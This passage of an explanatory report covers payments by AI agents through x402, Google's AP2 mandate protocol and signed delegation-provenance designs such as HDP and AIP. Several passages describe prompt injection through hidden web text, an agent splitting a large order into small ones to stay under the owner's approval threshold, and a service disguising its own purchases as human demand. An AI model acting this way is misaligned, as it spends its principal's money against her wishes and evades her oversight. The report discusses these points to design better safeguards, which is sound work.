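Any program can pay through x402, so a genuine purchase by software may not come from an AI agent. Hodge points out that a scheduled script and an agent leave identical records on the blockchain.

Hodge tried to isolate agents' payments in two stages. The first removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which cut the total from $52.7 million to $25.62 million. The second applied a loose and a strict test for agents. To pass the loose test, a wallet's payments had to average less than a dollar and vary in size. The strict test also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Of the remaining value, 7.5% passed the loose test and 0.6% passed the strict one, or roughly $1.9 million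 and $150,000 over sixteen months.

Both tests depend on the assumption that agents shop around while scripts repeat the same purchase. Hodge concedes that the tests may miss agents with a single job. The translation agent from the chair example would look like a script because it always pays the same tenth of a cent per word. Some AIs also propose purchases that a person approves one at a time. Base MCP, for example, connects AI assistants to a wallet and prompts the owner to confirm every payment, according to CryptoSlate.

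Ling and colleagues found a hint that people are behind some of the traffic. They measured how strongly each wallet's payments cluster at certain hours, where 0 means the payments are spread evenly around the clock. The median was 0.79 for wallets that paid services in the Bazaar and belonged to no identified operator, against 0.08 for wallets in the fictitious group. The higher score fits buyers whose orders follow someone's working day, although a script that runs every morning at nine would also score high.

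### What the payments buy

According to FintecDaily's account of the Chainalysis report, the largest category of purchases is inference, which means paying for an AI model's answers. Data and search services come next. American wallets made 88.1% of the payments for inference. According to ForkLog's summary of Keyrock's findings, agents buy data, computing power, software interfaces and content.

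Model calls and data are plausibly the largest categories of purchase, but their shares are uncertain. Hodge could sort only the merchants that TRM Labs had identified, and the mix changed completely within a year. Speculative tokens dominated in late 2025, alongside a burst of payments to one AI analysis service. In the first half of 2026, most of the money went to a single payment contract. Spending on AI services returned in the middle of that year through a router, an intermediary that passes payments on, which makes it harder to tell what the buyer wanted. Hodge also puts AI services and agent services in one category, so a question to a language model and a job for a translation agent would count as the same kind of purchase.

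Far fewer sellers are active than the number of listings suggests. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 offers on Base in the Bazaar, but these led to only 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10. When they sent a request to each of the 910 websites behind the offers, about half returned a price. In Bitquery's data, the median seller on Base earned $2.50 in August, and fewer than 6% of July's sellers received any payment that month. The small group of busier sellers looks more like a market. Of the roughly 1,300 with at least ten payments in July, about three quarters were still trading in August.

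### Are the payments getting larger?

In June 2026 Chainalysis reported that payments of $1 or more had risen from 49% to 95% of the value moved through x402, while payments between 10 cents and $1 had fallen from 46% to 4%. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* and crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* both date the starting figures to early 2025, but Coinbase didn't launch x402 until May of that year. The comparison ends in early 2026, so it probably spans only two or three quarters, with the PING episode in between.

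The percentages also measure the value of payments, not their number, so one payment of $1,000 counts as much as 100,000 payments of a cent. In the October report, 87% of payments were still 10 cents or less. Chainalysis took the shift as a sign that users were funding wallets for practical work, but money put into a wallet has not bought anything yet. The average payment, by contrast, fell from tens of cents in late 2025 to just under 4 cents in mid-August 2026, according to Cryptopolitan.

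### Data and models for firms

The most plausible near-term customers are firms whose agents need data or a specialised model mid-task. The product is digital and arrives at once, the firm already has a budget for it, and a bad purchase costs little. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) gives the examples of a research agent that decides it needs another dataset and a compliance agent that needs a sanctions check. Gong also cites a 2024 survey by British regulators in which 75% of financial firms already used AI. Of the uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but few ran entirely without people. Gong expects purchasing to develop in the same gradual way.

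This market is limited because a firm that needs the same data every day will sign a contract and pay a monthly invoice, as it does now. Paying per use is more helpful for the Polish sales figures, which the chair maker needs once from a seller she has never dealt with. In regulated finance, even a one-off purchase may be slow, because a new counterparty has to pass identity checks and open accounts. Gong therefore expects the early experiments to take place in decentralised finance, where a program can hold a wallet and trade without these steps. Gong still attributes the demand in such cases to a person or an institution, even when software decides on the particular purchase.

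### Orders that no payment record shows

The chair maker's agent pays several sellers, and one of them pays a supplier of its own. Few payments in the x402 record resemble this. Payments on Base mostly form stars, in which many wallets pay one central recipient, and the twenty largest stars account for 93% of those payments. On Solana, 95% of payers sent at least nine tenths of their payments to a single recipient. Ling and colleagues conclude that money hardly ever passes from one agent through a second to a third, but they tested only for groups of wallets in which money can travel from any member to any other. This test would miss a chain that runs one way, such as from the owner's agent to the translation agent to the terminology service, so the number of such chains is still unknown.

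Many orders between agents have no price. When an agent hands part of its work to another agent in the same firm, or starts several helpers on one cloud account, the firm gets a single computing bill at the end of the month. If the translation company ran its own terminology agent, the terminology check would still be three steps from the chair maker, but nobody would pay the 4 cents, so no count of payments would include the check.

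Traffic of this kind could easily exceed paid traffic. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal research platform. That figure doesn't measure how often the agents give one another work, but if each sent one order a minute to another agent, they would produce 43 million orders a day. That is more than twice the number of payments Bitquery counted on five blockchains in all of August.

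The claim that most requests to AI services now come from machines is therefore plausible but unproven. Testing it would require counting paid and unpaid requests together and establishing which ones a person sent. Payment data cannot show this, and software sends almost every x402 payment anyway because the protocol exists for that purpose. Machine requests can also easily outnumber human ones, since one human request can lead to many between machines. If the chair maker's agent orders 36 articles one at a time and the translation agent pays for 40 words separately, her one request leads to 78 orders between machines, including the sales figures and the computing power, all of which depend on her wanting a report.

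## How does a person authorise purchases they will never see?

The chair maker could approve every purchase herself. If each approval takes thirty seconds and her time is worth $30 an hour, each one costs her 25 cents. That is a small price for approving a $60 order, but it is about six times the price of a 4-cent terminology check. A thousand such checks would cost $40, and approving them one by one would take her more than eight hours, worth $250. She could instead approve a $40 budget once, for 25 cents, and would pay at most $40 for bad checks.

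The same arithmetic can help her choose which purchases to check. Suppose one purchase in a hundred is a mistake that she would catch by looking. An approval then saves her 1% of the price on average, so it is worth making only for purchases above $25. At the prices in her market report, she should look at the sales figures ($60) and the translation job ($36) but not at the computing power ($9). If one purchase in twenty is a mistake, the threshold falls to $5 and she should look at all three. This calculation assumes that a mistake loses her only the price. An error about fire-resistant foam could do more harm than that, but she wouldn't find it by looking at an order for forty words.

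A standing authorisation is permission a person gives in advance for purchases they will not see individually. A spending limit in the owner's wallet can enforce that permission, but a seller paid through plain x402 cannot see the limit. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to give sellers and payment companies a record they can check.

### Mandates in AP2

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with three kinds of mandate: an Intent Mandate for what the user wanted, a Cart Mandate for a particular basket of goods, and a Payment Mandate for the payment. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. The Payment Mandate covers the amount and means of payment and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either mandate can be open, setting conditions for a purchase the agent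 has yet to find, or closed, authorising a single, fully specified purchase.

In AP2, a purchase involves three roles besides the seller and the buyer's agent, which AP2 calls the shopping agent. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's means of payment. A payment processor collects the money for the seller. A trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads a mandate and agrees to it. No language model may run the trusted surface, and every check of a mandate must run in ordinary code that gives the same answer each time.

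The limits are this strict because Google's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. They therefore treat every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker. The limits have to hold even after hidden text on a web page has made the agent act against its user.

### A purchase with the owner present

Suppose the owner wants to approve the purchase of the sales figures herself. Her agent finds the table and asks the data seller for a final offer, which the seller signs. The agent asks the credential provider which cards or accounts are available and picks one. It then drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate and passes them to the trusted surface. The owner reads them on her phone and confirms with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both.

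Next, the agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token that works only for this purchase. The seller receives the token with the Checkout Mandate and compares the mandate with its current offer before taking payment. Both mandates contain a hash of the offer, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word of the text. The hash lets the payment processor confirm that the payment belongs to this order. Afterwards, the seller and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

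All this adds little to an ordinary online checkout, as AP2 acknowledges. If the owner is there to approve the final price, she can often buy directly on the seller's website.

### A purchase in her absence

Mandates are more useful when the owner is at a trade fair and leaves the purchase to her agent. Before she goes, the agent tells her what it thinks she wants and drafts open mandates that let it buy either of two tables of figures from any of three sellers, for at most $60, by Thursday night. She confirms these on the trusted surface. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, a code that lets others check its signature. A thief who copied the mandates could not use them without the matching secret key.

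When the agent finds a suitable table, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them along with the open ones. The seller checks the product and its own name against the conditions, and the credential provider checks the price and the payee. The agent reveals only the conditions that apply, so the seller can confirm it is on the owner's list without learning who else is.

A company that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed. It can then send the agent back to the owner for direct approval. A seller that is unsure whether it can supply what the owner wants can also insist on hearing from her.

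| Record | Who signs if the owner is present | Who signs if she is absent | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's offer | The seller | The seller | The seller, when the mandate comes back |
| Open mandates | Nobody, since there are none | The owner, or her agent's provider for her | The seller checks the Checkout Mandate, the payment companies the Payment Mandate |
| Closed mandates | The owner, or her agent's provider for her | Her agent | The same companies |
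| Receipts | The seller and its payment processor | The seller and its payment processor | Anyone settling a dispute |

### What the signature proves

AP2 allows a mandate to be signed either with a key tied to the owner's digital credential or with a key belonging to the company that provides her agent. In the first arrangement, an outside body, such as a card issuer, gives her the credential, and the trusted surface signs with the credential's key. In the second, the provider shows her the mandate in its own app and then signs with its own key. The AP2 documentation has samples of both. When the provider signs, it is vouching that its customer agreed, so a seller has to decide whether to trust that provider. One company may also fill several or all of the roles, which means it checks its own work.

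If the companies involved do their part, a mandate is good evidence only that somebody with control of the key accepted its conditions, that nobody has altered them since, and that the purchase satisfies them. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what each party saw, which would settle an argument about whether the owner allowed $60 or $600.

The evidence is weaker on whether a person was involved at all. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports a talk by Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity company iProov. He argued that a password or a passkey (a cryptographic replacement for a password) cannot show whether the human or the agent approved a purchase. AP2 requires providers to keep the signing key out of the agent's reach, but this solves the problem only where they comply. Forrest proposes a live face check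 at the moment of approval. His company sells such checks, but the problem he describes is real for anyone whose agent can operate their phone or computer.

A face check would still not show that the user understood what she approved. The agent works out what she wants before drafting the conditions, and AP2 leaves the method out of scope. One example in the documentation is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to turn into a condition. But the standard conditions cover products, sellers, amounts, dates and means of payment, not closeness to a stage, so the agent would have to decide which tickets count as close and list their product codes. If it lists seats behind a pillar, the user will probably approve them, and every later check will pass because the tickets match the conditions she signed.

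A mandate cannot show that the person who gave it foresaw the purchases that would follow from the one she authorised. A chair maker may understand every word of a mandate for translations and still not know that translators pay for terminology checks.

### A thousand purchases on one mandate

An open mandate normally covers one purchase. For the $40 budget, the owner would need a Payment Mandate with two more conditions. A recurrence condition lets the agent reuse the mandate, either on demand or at intervals from daily to annual, and may set a maximum number of uses. A budget condition limits the total. Before each payment, the company checking the mandate adds the new amount to what the agent has already spent under it.

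The Checkout Mandate is harder to adapt. Its list of products has to match a whole order, so the owner can't authorise a thousand checks and let the agent buy them in a thousand separate orders. According to the AP2 documentation, a future version could allow this but would have to prevent duplicate orders. For now, she would probably have to leave the products out and name only the sellers. A general rule also forbids presenting an open mandate again unless the last attempt failed. The recurrence condition must be an exception, though the specification leaves open how the two fit together.

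AP2 records payments in whole cents, so the terminology service could charge 4 cents for forty words but not a tenth of a cent for one. AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about units. Its definition of a price ceiling uses cents, so $200 is 20000, but its example of a budget gives $1,000 as 1000.00. A programmer who wrote a $200 budget as 20000 might allow the agent to spend $20,000.

Somebody also has to track how much of the budget has been spent. This is simple if one wallet company sees every payment, but harder if several banks, sellers and processors need to know how much is left. A signature can prove what the customer agreed to, but a seller also needs to know what has happened since. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, has drafted a framework for this problem and asked for comments by 30 September 2026. It proposes "Intent Services", shared records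 in which the companies involved can register what a customer authorised and look up its current state. The draft covers recurring purchases, cumulative budgets and what happens after a payment.

### The move to the FIDO Alliance

On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry association behind passkeys, announced that Google had contributed AP2 to the Alliance's standards work. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework it had developed with Google to work alongside AP2. Like AP2, Verifiable Intent is meant to create a record of what a customer authorised that banks, merchants and payment networks can all rely on.

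Two working groups share the task. A new group on agent authentication is working out how people can delegate actions to agents without handing over their passwords, and how services can tell a user's actions from an agent's. Its first chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. An existing group on payments, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is writing the rules for purchases. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* presents AP2 and Verifiable Intent as a starting point for specifications still under development. In September 2026, Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* also described the protocols from Google, Mastercard and Visa as work in progress. The involvement of these three companies probably makes sellers more likely to adopt whatever the groups agree on, but the companies also have an interest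 in rules that make delegated spending easy.

### When an agent hires another agent

Early on, Google listed transactions across many merchants as a long-term aim for AP2. Version 0.2 partly supports this by letting an owner name several acceptable sellers and spread a budget over them, but each checkout is with a single seller. The protocol does not cover purchases that pass from one agent to another, though it notes that one shopping agent could in principle delegate a mandate to another.

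In the chair example, the owner's agent might hand part of the shopping to a specialist agent that spends her money directly. Version 0.2 of AP2 has no procedure for that, and the specialist could not close her open mandates because they name her own agent's key. But the translation agent merely sells to her, so AP2 treats it as a merchant, and her mandate ends when she has paid it.

The terminology check would need a separate mandate from the translation company. AP2 defines a user as a human who sets the task and provides the financial authority, so the user would have to be someone at that company. A manager there might have signed a standing authorisation in the spring for up to $5 a day in terminology checks, before the chair maker considered Poland. The check then passes the authority reading, because a person granted the permission the translation agent used. But the manager was not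 the person who wanted the report, and had never heard of it. Proving a connection between the two people would take a record that follows the work across hops, which neither person's mandate provides.

### What each limit leaves to the agent

The owner can limit her agent in other ways besides a budget. They differ in what they prevent and how much of her attention they need.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves to the agent |
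|---|---|---|
| Budget | Spending more than a fixed total | What to buy, from whom and how often |
| Price ceiling | A single expensive mistake | The number of purchases, and so the total |
| Seller list | Payments to strangers | What to buy from the listed sellers, and how much |
| Expiry date | Purchases after the task is over | Everything before that date |
| Approval threshold | Large purchases without a person's consent | Everything below the threshold, including a large order split into small ones |
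| Sampled audit | Repeated bad purchases going unnoticed | Every purchase, since the audit comes afterwards |
| Revocation | Further purchases once the owner objects | Everything until she notices and the sellers find out |

A budget is the most dependable of these because it works while she is asleep. Revocation depends on her reacting in time. One wallet on Base made three purchases a second for weeks, and at that rate an agent could make a thousand 4-cent purchases in less than six minutes.

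Revocation is also the least developed part of AP2. The AP2 documentation recommends that agents let users manage their active mandates and notify them of activity, but it gives no procedure for telling sellers that a user has cancelled a mandate. Google relies more on short lifetimes. The sample open mandates expire after an hour, which is long enough to buy a pair of shoes but too short for a job that takes days, such as preparing a report by Friday. The FIDO Alliance lists revocation among its aims for letting agents sign in on a user's behalf.

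Seller lists have the opposite weakness. They are strict, but the owner has to know the market before she delegates the work. She has never bought Polish sales figures, so her agent would have to suggest the sellers as well as choose among them. The agent's list would protect her against a later attack, because hidden text on a web page can't add a name once she has signed. But it wouldn't protect her if somebody had already misled the agent when it made the list.

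Approval thresholds suit a buyer with a few large purchases and many small ones. AP2 has no separate condition for them, but a price ceiling can work the same way if the agent asks the owner to approve anything above it. With a threshold of $25, she would see two of her agent's four kinds of order in a busy month, the sales figures and the translations. She would never see the orders for computing power or the occasional small lookup. An agent could avoid her review by ordering the 36 articles one at a time for a dollar each, which is how the translation agent already sells them, so she needs to set a budget as well as a threshold.

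Audits take more attention than setting a budget, but they can reveal problems that numerical limits miss. Checking 20 of a thousand purchases at random, for thirty seconds each, would take the owner ten minutes, or $5 of her time. If 5% of the purchases were bad, she would have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one. Checking 50 raises the chance to 92% and the cost to $12.50, nearly a third of the $40 budget. If only 1% were bad, even 50 checks would probably find nothing. Under AP2, the agent keeps each mandate with its receipt, so she would have an orderly record of what it bought, but thirty seconds would not be long enough to judge whether a translation was any good.

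AP2 makes such limits enforceable but requires hardly any of them. It only recommends expiry dates, budgets and seller lists are optional, and a recurrence condition needs no maximum. A provider could offer customers a mandate to buy on demand, with no total limit and no end date, and the signature would be as valid as one on a mandate for a single pair of shoes.

### Is broad permission still consent?

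One view is that a broad standing authorisation is consent in name only. A person who signs for "up to $200, any seller, until Friday" has not agreed to buy computing power or Polish trade news, because she never considered either. Her agent wrote the conditions, and she approved them by pressing her finger on a screen. On this view, the signature mainly helps companies, which can later use it as evidence that she agreed.

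The usual answer is that people have always delegated purchases. A company gives an office manager a card with a monthly limit, and the printer paper bought with it is considered authorised even if the director never sees the receipts. An investor can let a broker choose which shares to buy. Both the company and the investor agree to let someone else make a certain kind of decision within limits.

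Asking people for approval more often may not produce better consent. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads identity work in the cybersecurity division of the US standards agency NIST, warned of "consent exhaustion" at a FIDO conference, according to Biometric Update. A person who faces a thousand prompts in a day will stop reading them. Her thousandth approval is probably less meaningful as consent than one carefully considered decision about a budget.

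The comparison with employees and brokers has limits. An office manager knows the business, notices when an order makes no sense and could lose her job over a bad one. Brokers have professional duties and owe their clients an account of their trades. Speakers at the same conference pointed out that the law of delegation developed around human representatives such as estate agents. Who legally counts as the buyer when software places the order is a separate question. An agent may understand the task as well as a new employee does, but one misleading web page can redirect it without any hesitation on its part. Few managers have ever supervised a hundred buyers at once, but Forrest noted that some people already have more than a hundred agents working for them.

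The reply works for the total spending but not for the individual purchases. The chair maker knows what $200 is worth and why she wants the report, so she can meaningfully accept the risk of losing $200 on it. She has not formed a view on whether anyone should buy a terminology check, and a mandate cannot give her one. Under the authority reading, which requires only that a person granted the permission, accepting the risk is enough if she could say roughly how much she stands to lose and what for.

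By that standard, how long a mandate lasts matters more than how much it covers. The owner can still remember approving a wide mandate that ends on Friday, but a narrow one that renews every month can continue after she has lost interest in the work. Requiring a new approval each month for a $40 budget would cost her 25 cents, or about 0.6% of the budget, and the purchases would stop if she ignored the prompt.

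## Can a request be traced back to a person through several agents?

The chair maker's mandate covers only her agent's order to the translation agent. Adding one more order to her chain tests the origin reading further down. The terminology service cannot settle a Polish term for fire-resistant foam, so it pays 2 cents to look the term up in a database of safety standards. This lookup is the fourth hop, one after the terminology check. The database company has an order and a payment, but it may also want to know whether a person started the chain, and who that was.

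Researchers use the term "delegation provenance" for evidence of who delegated what to whom, from the first principal to the last agent. In 2026, several groups proposed ways to record it, mostly with ordinary digital signatures.

### What web authorisation records

People often let one program use another without sharing a password, for example when a scheduling app reads their calendar. The usual standard for this is OAuth. The calendar company asks the user for consent and gives the app an access token, a piece of data that lets it use the calendar for a stated purpose.

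Longer chains need an extension called token exchange. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes how an agent exchanges its token for a new one that has separate entries for the user and for the agent acting for the user. These entries can be nested, so a token at the third hop could show that the terminology service is acting for the translation agent, which is acting for the owner's agent, which is acting for the owner.

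That records the chain but does not limit what each agent in it may do. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that token exchange has no step that works out a smaller permission for each hop. If the owner's agent may read her whole product catalogue, the terminology service could receive a token that correctly identifies it as third in the chain but still lets it read the whole catalogue.

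Many companies don't get as far as token exchange. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% used shared keys for them. If all the translation company's agents use one key, its suppliers cannot tell which agent placed an order or for whom.

### A signed chain over four hops

The main alternative starts with a root, which is an authorisation that the owner signs. Each agent that passes work on adds and signs a link that names the next agent and states what it may do. The link may grant no more permission than the agent adding it holds, a rule called attenuation.

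Suppose the owner lets her agent share the product catalogue, because a translator needs to know which foams she uses. Suppose also that the agents further down the chain spend from her budget. In the earlier version, the translation agent paid its suppliers out of its own fee.

| Hop | Who signs | Who receives the permission | Money | Access to the catalogue | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
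| 1 | The owner | Her agent | Up to $200 | All of it | Friday |
| 2 | Her agent | The translation agent | Up to $40 | The upholstery pages | Thursday |
| 3 | The translation agent | The terminology service | Up to $1 | The list of foams | Wednesday |
| 4 | The terminology service | The standards database | 2 cents | One foam | Wednesday |

The database's software checks the chain from the bottom up. In the version *AgentCap* (2026) describes, the verifier examines the signature on each link, compares the permission with the one above it and confirms that nobody has revoked the link. It checks the signature on the root last. If the translation agent had tried to give the terminology service $50, the comparison would fail because the agent's own permission covers only $40. Every link has to be valid at the time of the check, so if the owner cancels the first one, the other three stop working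 too.

Cancellation is more complicated when customers share a supplier. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of such designs, describes a system called VERA that keeps a shared agent available as long as at least one independent line of permission to it is still valid. The owner could then withdraw her permission without cutting off the terminology service's other customers.

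Software can easily check that $1 is less than $40, but it can check that "the list of foams" lies within "the upholstery pages" only if both companies describe the catalogue in the same terms. Otsuka and colleagues report that services have no shared vocabulary for such comparisons. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the problem also appeared in tests of delegation between A2A agents, where a case of widened permission showed that nothing was narrowing permissions according to their meaning.

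Someone or something also has to choose the narrower permission. In one design in the review, a language model may make that choice, and cryptography then stops agents further down from widening the permission. If the model grants access to the whole catalogue when the upholstery pages would be enough, every signature will still be valid.

### Human Delegation Provenance

Part of this design is ready to use. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) presents Human Delegation Provenance, a protocol from March 2026 with a published specification and free software. Its token is a file that travels with the task. The file starts with the time of issue, an expiry time and a session identifier, followed by the person's identity, what the person authorised, and a growing list of hops.

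The owner's part would include a sentence in plain language, such as "Write a report on the Polish market for office chairs by Friday." It would also state how confidential the data is, whether agents may send it over the network and whether they may store it. She could add a list of permitted tools and a maximum number of hops. The format has no field for money, so she would probably have to put the $200 limit in the plain-language sentence.

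The issuer, usually software acting for the owner, signs all this. When her agent hires the translation agent, the token gains an entry with a number, the agent's identity, the time and a short summary of the action. The signature on this entry covers the entry itself, every earlier entry and the root signature. If someone later altered the second entry, the signatures on the second, third and fourth would fail.

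The database would then check the protocol version, the expiry time, the root signature, the hop numbering, the signature on each hop, the maximum number of hops and the session. These checks need only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and a clock, whereas token exchange depends on a server being available each time.

Version 0.1 of HDP falls short of the four-hop design because the issuer's key signs every hop. A signature therefore proves that the issuer recorded the hop, but not that the named agent made it. The issuer also has to be reachable whenever an agent delegates, unless the agents hold copies of its secret key, and then any of them could write entries in another's name. Dalugoda plans to give agents separate keys in version 0.2.

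HDP also has no attenuation, meaning that permissions do not narrow as they pass from one agent to the next. The owner's original permission stays in the token unchanged, and other software has to decide whether a particular action falls within it. The token is therefore much better evidence of where a request came from than of whether an action was authorized. If a prompt injection makes an agent act without adding a hop, the gap is visible, but HDP cannot detect an injection that leads a legitimate agent to add a proper hop with a misleading summary.

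Session identifiers are harder to use between strangers, because the issuer and the agents' software agree on them in advance. This is easy inside one company, but the chair maker has never used the standards database, so the database has no session to compare and another system would have to supply the identifier. The token's default lifetime of 24 hours is also too short for her report, although she could set a longer one or issue a new token that refers to the old one.

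### Permissions that shrink and budgets that don't

Muruaga gives attenuation an exact definition. A permission S has four parts: the resources an agent may use (R), the kinds of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it must not perform (X). When one agent delegates to another, the system combines the first agent's permission with the one that the second agent's role allows:

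S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When two permissions are combined, the first three parts keep only what both contain, and the prohibitions from both apply, so the result never allows more than either one did alone. If the owner's agent may read files and send email, and the translation agent's role allows it to read files and write translations, the combined permission covers only reading files. X forbids combinations of actions that are harmless separately. For example, the owner might allow an agent to read confidential designs and to write to outside suppliers, but not to do both in one session.

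Software outside the language model does this calculation, so a misled agent cannot change the result. Muruaga measured a delay of 0.24 milliseconds at the 99th percentile on an otherwise idle machine. The restrictions affected speed less than usefulness, which fell by 8.6 percentage points in one test setting and 13.9 in the other.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, reaches a similar rule by treating the whole chain as one composite principal, which may do only what every unexpired permission along the chain allows. This prevents a translation agent from using its own broad access on behalf of a customer who has none, which could happen in existing systems because they usually check only the most recent caller.

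Attenuation, where each agent passes on less authority than it has, does not by itself protect a budget. Suppose the owner's agent has $200 to spend and allows two translation agents to spend $150 each. Together they can spend $300. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that two branches can each hold the right to use the last unit of a resource, and checking signatures does not determine which of them gets it. Somebody has to keep a running balance or set money aside for each branch. A single company can do that on one server, but a chain of independent companies would have to agree on who does it.

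### Proof of who sent what

The tokens in *AIP* (2026) combine the two halves of the design. Each token identifies the agents, carries a permission that narrows as it passes from agent to agent, and records each handoff. In a test with several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the checks added 2.35 milliseconds to a process that took nearly three seconds. A token can include a dollar limit, but the limit applies only to that token and has the same weakness as the $150 permissions.

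None of this shows what an agent delivered. If the terminology service confuses two grades of foam, the owner may want proof that the mistake came from that service and not from the translation agent. In the scheme from *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026), each company's server signs a hash of whatever its agent sends out, using a key the agent never holds. The signature proves which company released the text, but not that the text is correct.

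Liu and Yu also require both companies to sign the link between them. In simpler designs only the supplier signs, naming its customer. A service that wanted its own purchases to look like human demand could then attach them to the chair maker's order, and so could a thief with a copy of the service's key. Requiring both signatures prevents this unless the two companies collude or the thief has both keys. But the customer's server must be online to respond when the order goes out, or the delegation fails.

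They tested the design on one laptop, with three programs playing the parts of separate companies. Tasks with signatures on both sides averaged 813.1 milliseconds, 5.5% longer than the 770.8 milliseconds without any evidence. That percentage is rough, because the simpler design with one signature was slower still, at 826.2 milliseconds over the same number of tasks. Most of the time was spent on the language model's reply, which varies from run to run.

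*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, November 2026) proposes the Verified Execution Trace, which records even more. The user signs the task, a deadline and a list of agents allowed to work on it. Each agent then signs a message containing the work it has done, the work that remains and a hash of the previous message. It passes the trace so far to the next agent, and the user receives the complete trace at the end.

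If something goes wrong, an auditing program checks the signatures, and a language model then reads the steps and names a culprit. Laws and colleagues put one malicious agent at random into teams of four. On average, the auditor's suspects included the malicious agent 98% of the time. Precision was lower, at 83%, because a broken link implicates the agents at both ends. The language model was instructed that exactly one agent was an adversary, so the experiment could not measure how often it would accuse an agent after an honest mistake.

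In the chair example, the owner would have to put the terminology service and the standards database on the list of permitted agents before the work began, but she has heard of neither. She could approve every agent in a large directory, but then the list would exclude hardly anyone.

| Design | What it adds | Reported cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Delegation Provenance | The person, the stated request and every hop in one file | Under 2 ms and 4 to 8 kilobytes for 10 hops | No test described |
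| Invocation-bound capability tokens | A permission that narrows at each hop | 2.35 ms per task and 340 to 380 bytes per link | A test with several agents |
| Composite principal | A decision based on the whole chain | A few millionths of a second per decision | The decision software alone |
| Attested outputs and co-signed links | Proof of what each company sent, and consent from both sides | 42.3 ms and about 2 kilobytes per task | 30 tasks on a laptop |
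| Verified Execution Trace | The work done at every step | Negligible beside the time for model replies | 20 tasks, each run five times |

The figures are not directly comparable, because some cover one decision and others a whole task. But all are small enough that computing time is unlikely to stop anyone from tracing a 4-cent order.

### Is anybody using this?

Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources in April 2026 and concluded that no deployed protocol could prove cryptographically which person had authorised which agent to take a particular action at the third or fourth hop. The terminology check and the database lookup are at this distance. The protocols lacked a widely used token format that carries the whole chain. In the Gravitee survey, only 24.4% of organisations could see all communication between their agents.

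According to Dalugoda, the *2025 AI Agent Index* found that only one of 30 agent systems, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. The signature helps a website recognise the agent, but it doesn't identify the user and gives no information about agents further down the chain, so it falls short of delegation provenance.

Later research is slightly less absolute than the April finding but has not overturned it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), which covers work up to the middle of the year, requires that a person be able to trace an agent's important actions to a human, confine them to what that human delegated, and contest them afterwards. Few documented deployments reliably met all three requirements from end to end. The paper describes limits on combined actions and enforcement while an agent is running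 as the two main unsolved problems.

The newer designs have not yet been shown to work between independent companies. *AIP* lists a trial in real workflows across organisations as a next step. Liu and Yu also ran their system on three cloud servers, where all 1,000 valid chains passed, but they controlled every server. Laws and colleagues tested theirs on benchmark puzzles.

Literature reviews can miss commercial systems that nobody has written about. A company that runs every agent in a chain may also be able to find the person behind an order in its own logs, without a protocol for doing so. Its auditors might accept that, but the people who run the standards database can't see those logs and would have to rely on the company's account.

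### What counts as the root

A signature at the root, like the signature on a mandate, proves only that a person or program controlled a key. HDP lets the issuer attach a credential showing that the principal is a real human, but this is optional, and the person can be identified by a code that means nothing to outsiders.

The root will often be a program or a company account rather than a person. Programs have their own accounts, and Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of company systems that found 144 of these non-human identities for every human one. In AgentCap, the root key belongs to a policy engine, a program that applies an organisation's rules. If the data seller's forecasting agent orders translations through a company account, the trace will end at that account, with every signature valid. Such an order meets the loose version of the origin reading but not the strict one. The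 verifier can distinguish it from an order requested by a person only if the root records who approved what, and when.

An order may also trace back to two people. In the earlier version of the chair example, the translation company's manager had approved the spending on terminology checks months before the chair maker asked for her report. The manager gave permission to spend the 4 cents, but the chair maker's request was the reason for spending it. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two records for cases like this, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where the information behind an action came from. Signed-chain designs mostly record the first. HDP can link tokens from two people, but it is designed for people who share a session, and the manager gave approval months before the chair maker's session began.

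A genuine root can also cover far too many orders. The translation agent could place ten thousand terminology checks and attach the chair maker's valid request to each. All of them would trace back to her, whether or not they helped her. Liu and Yu's scheme can cap the number of orders under one link, but somebody has to set the cap and count the orders.

### One seller that does not take part

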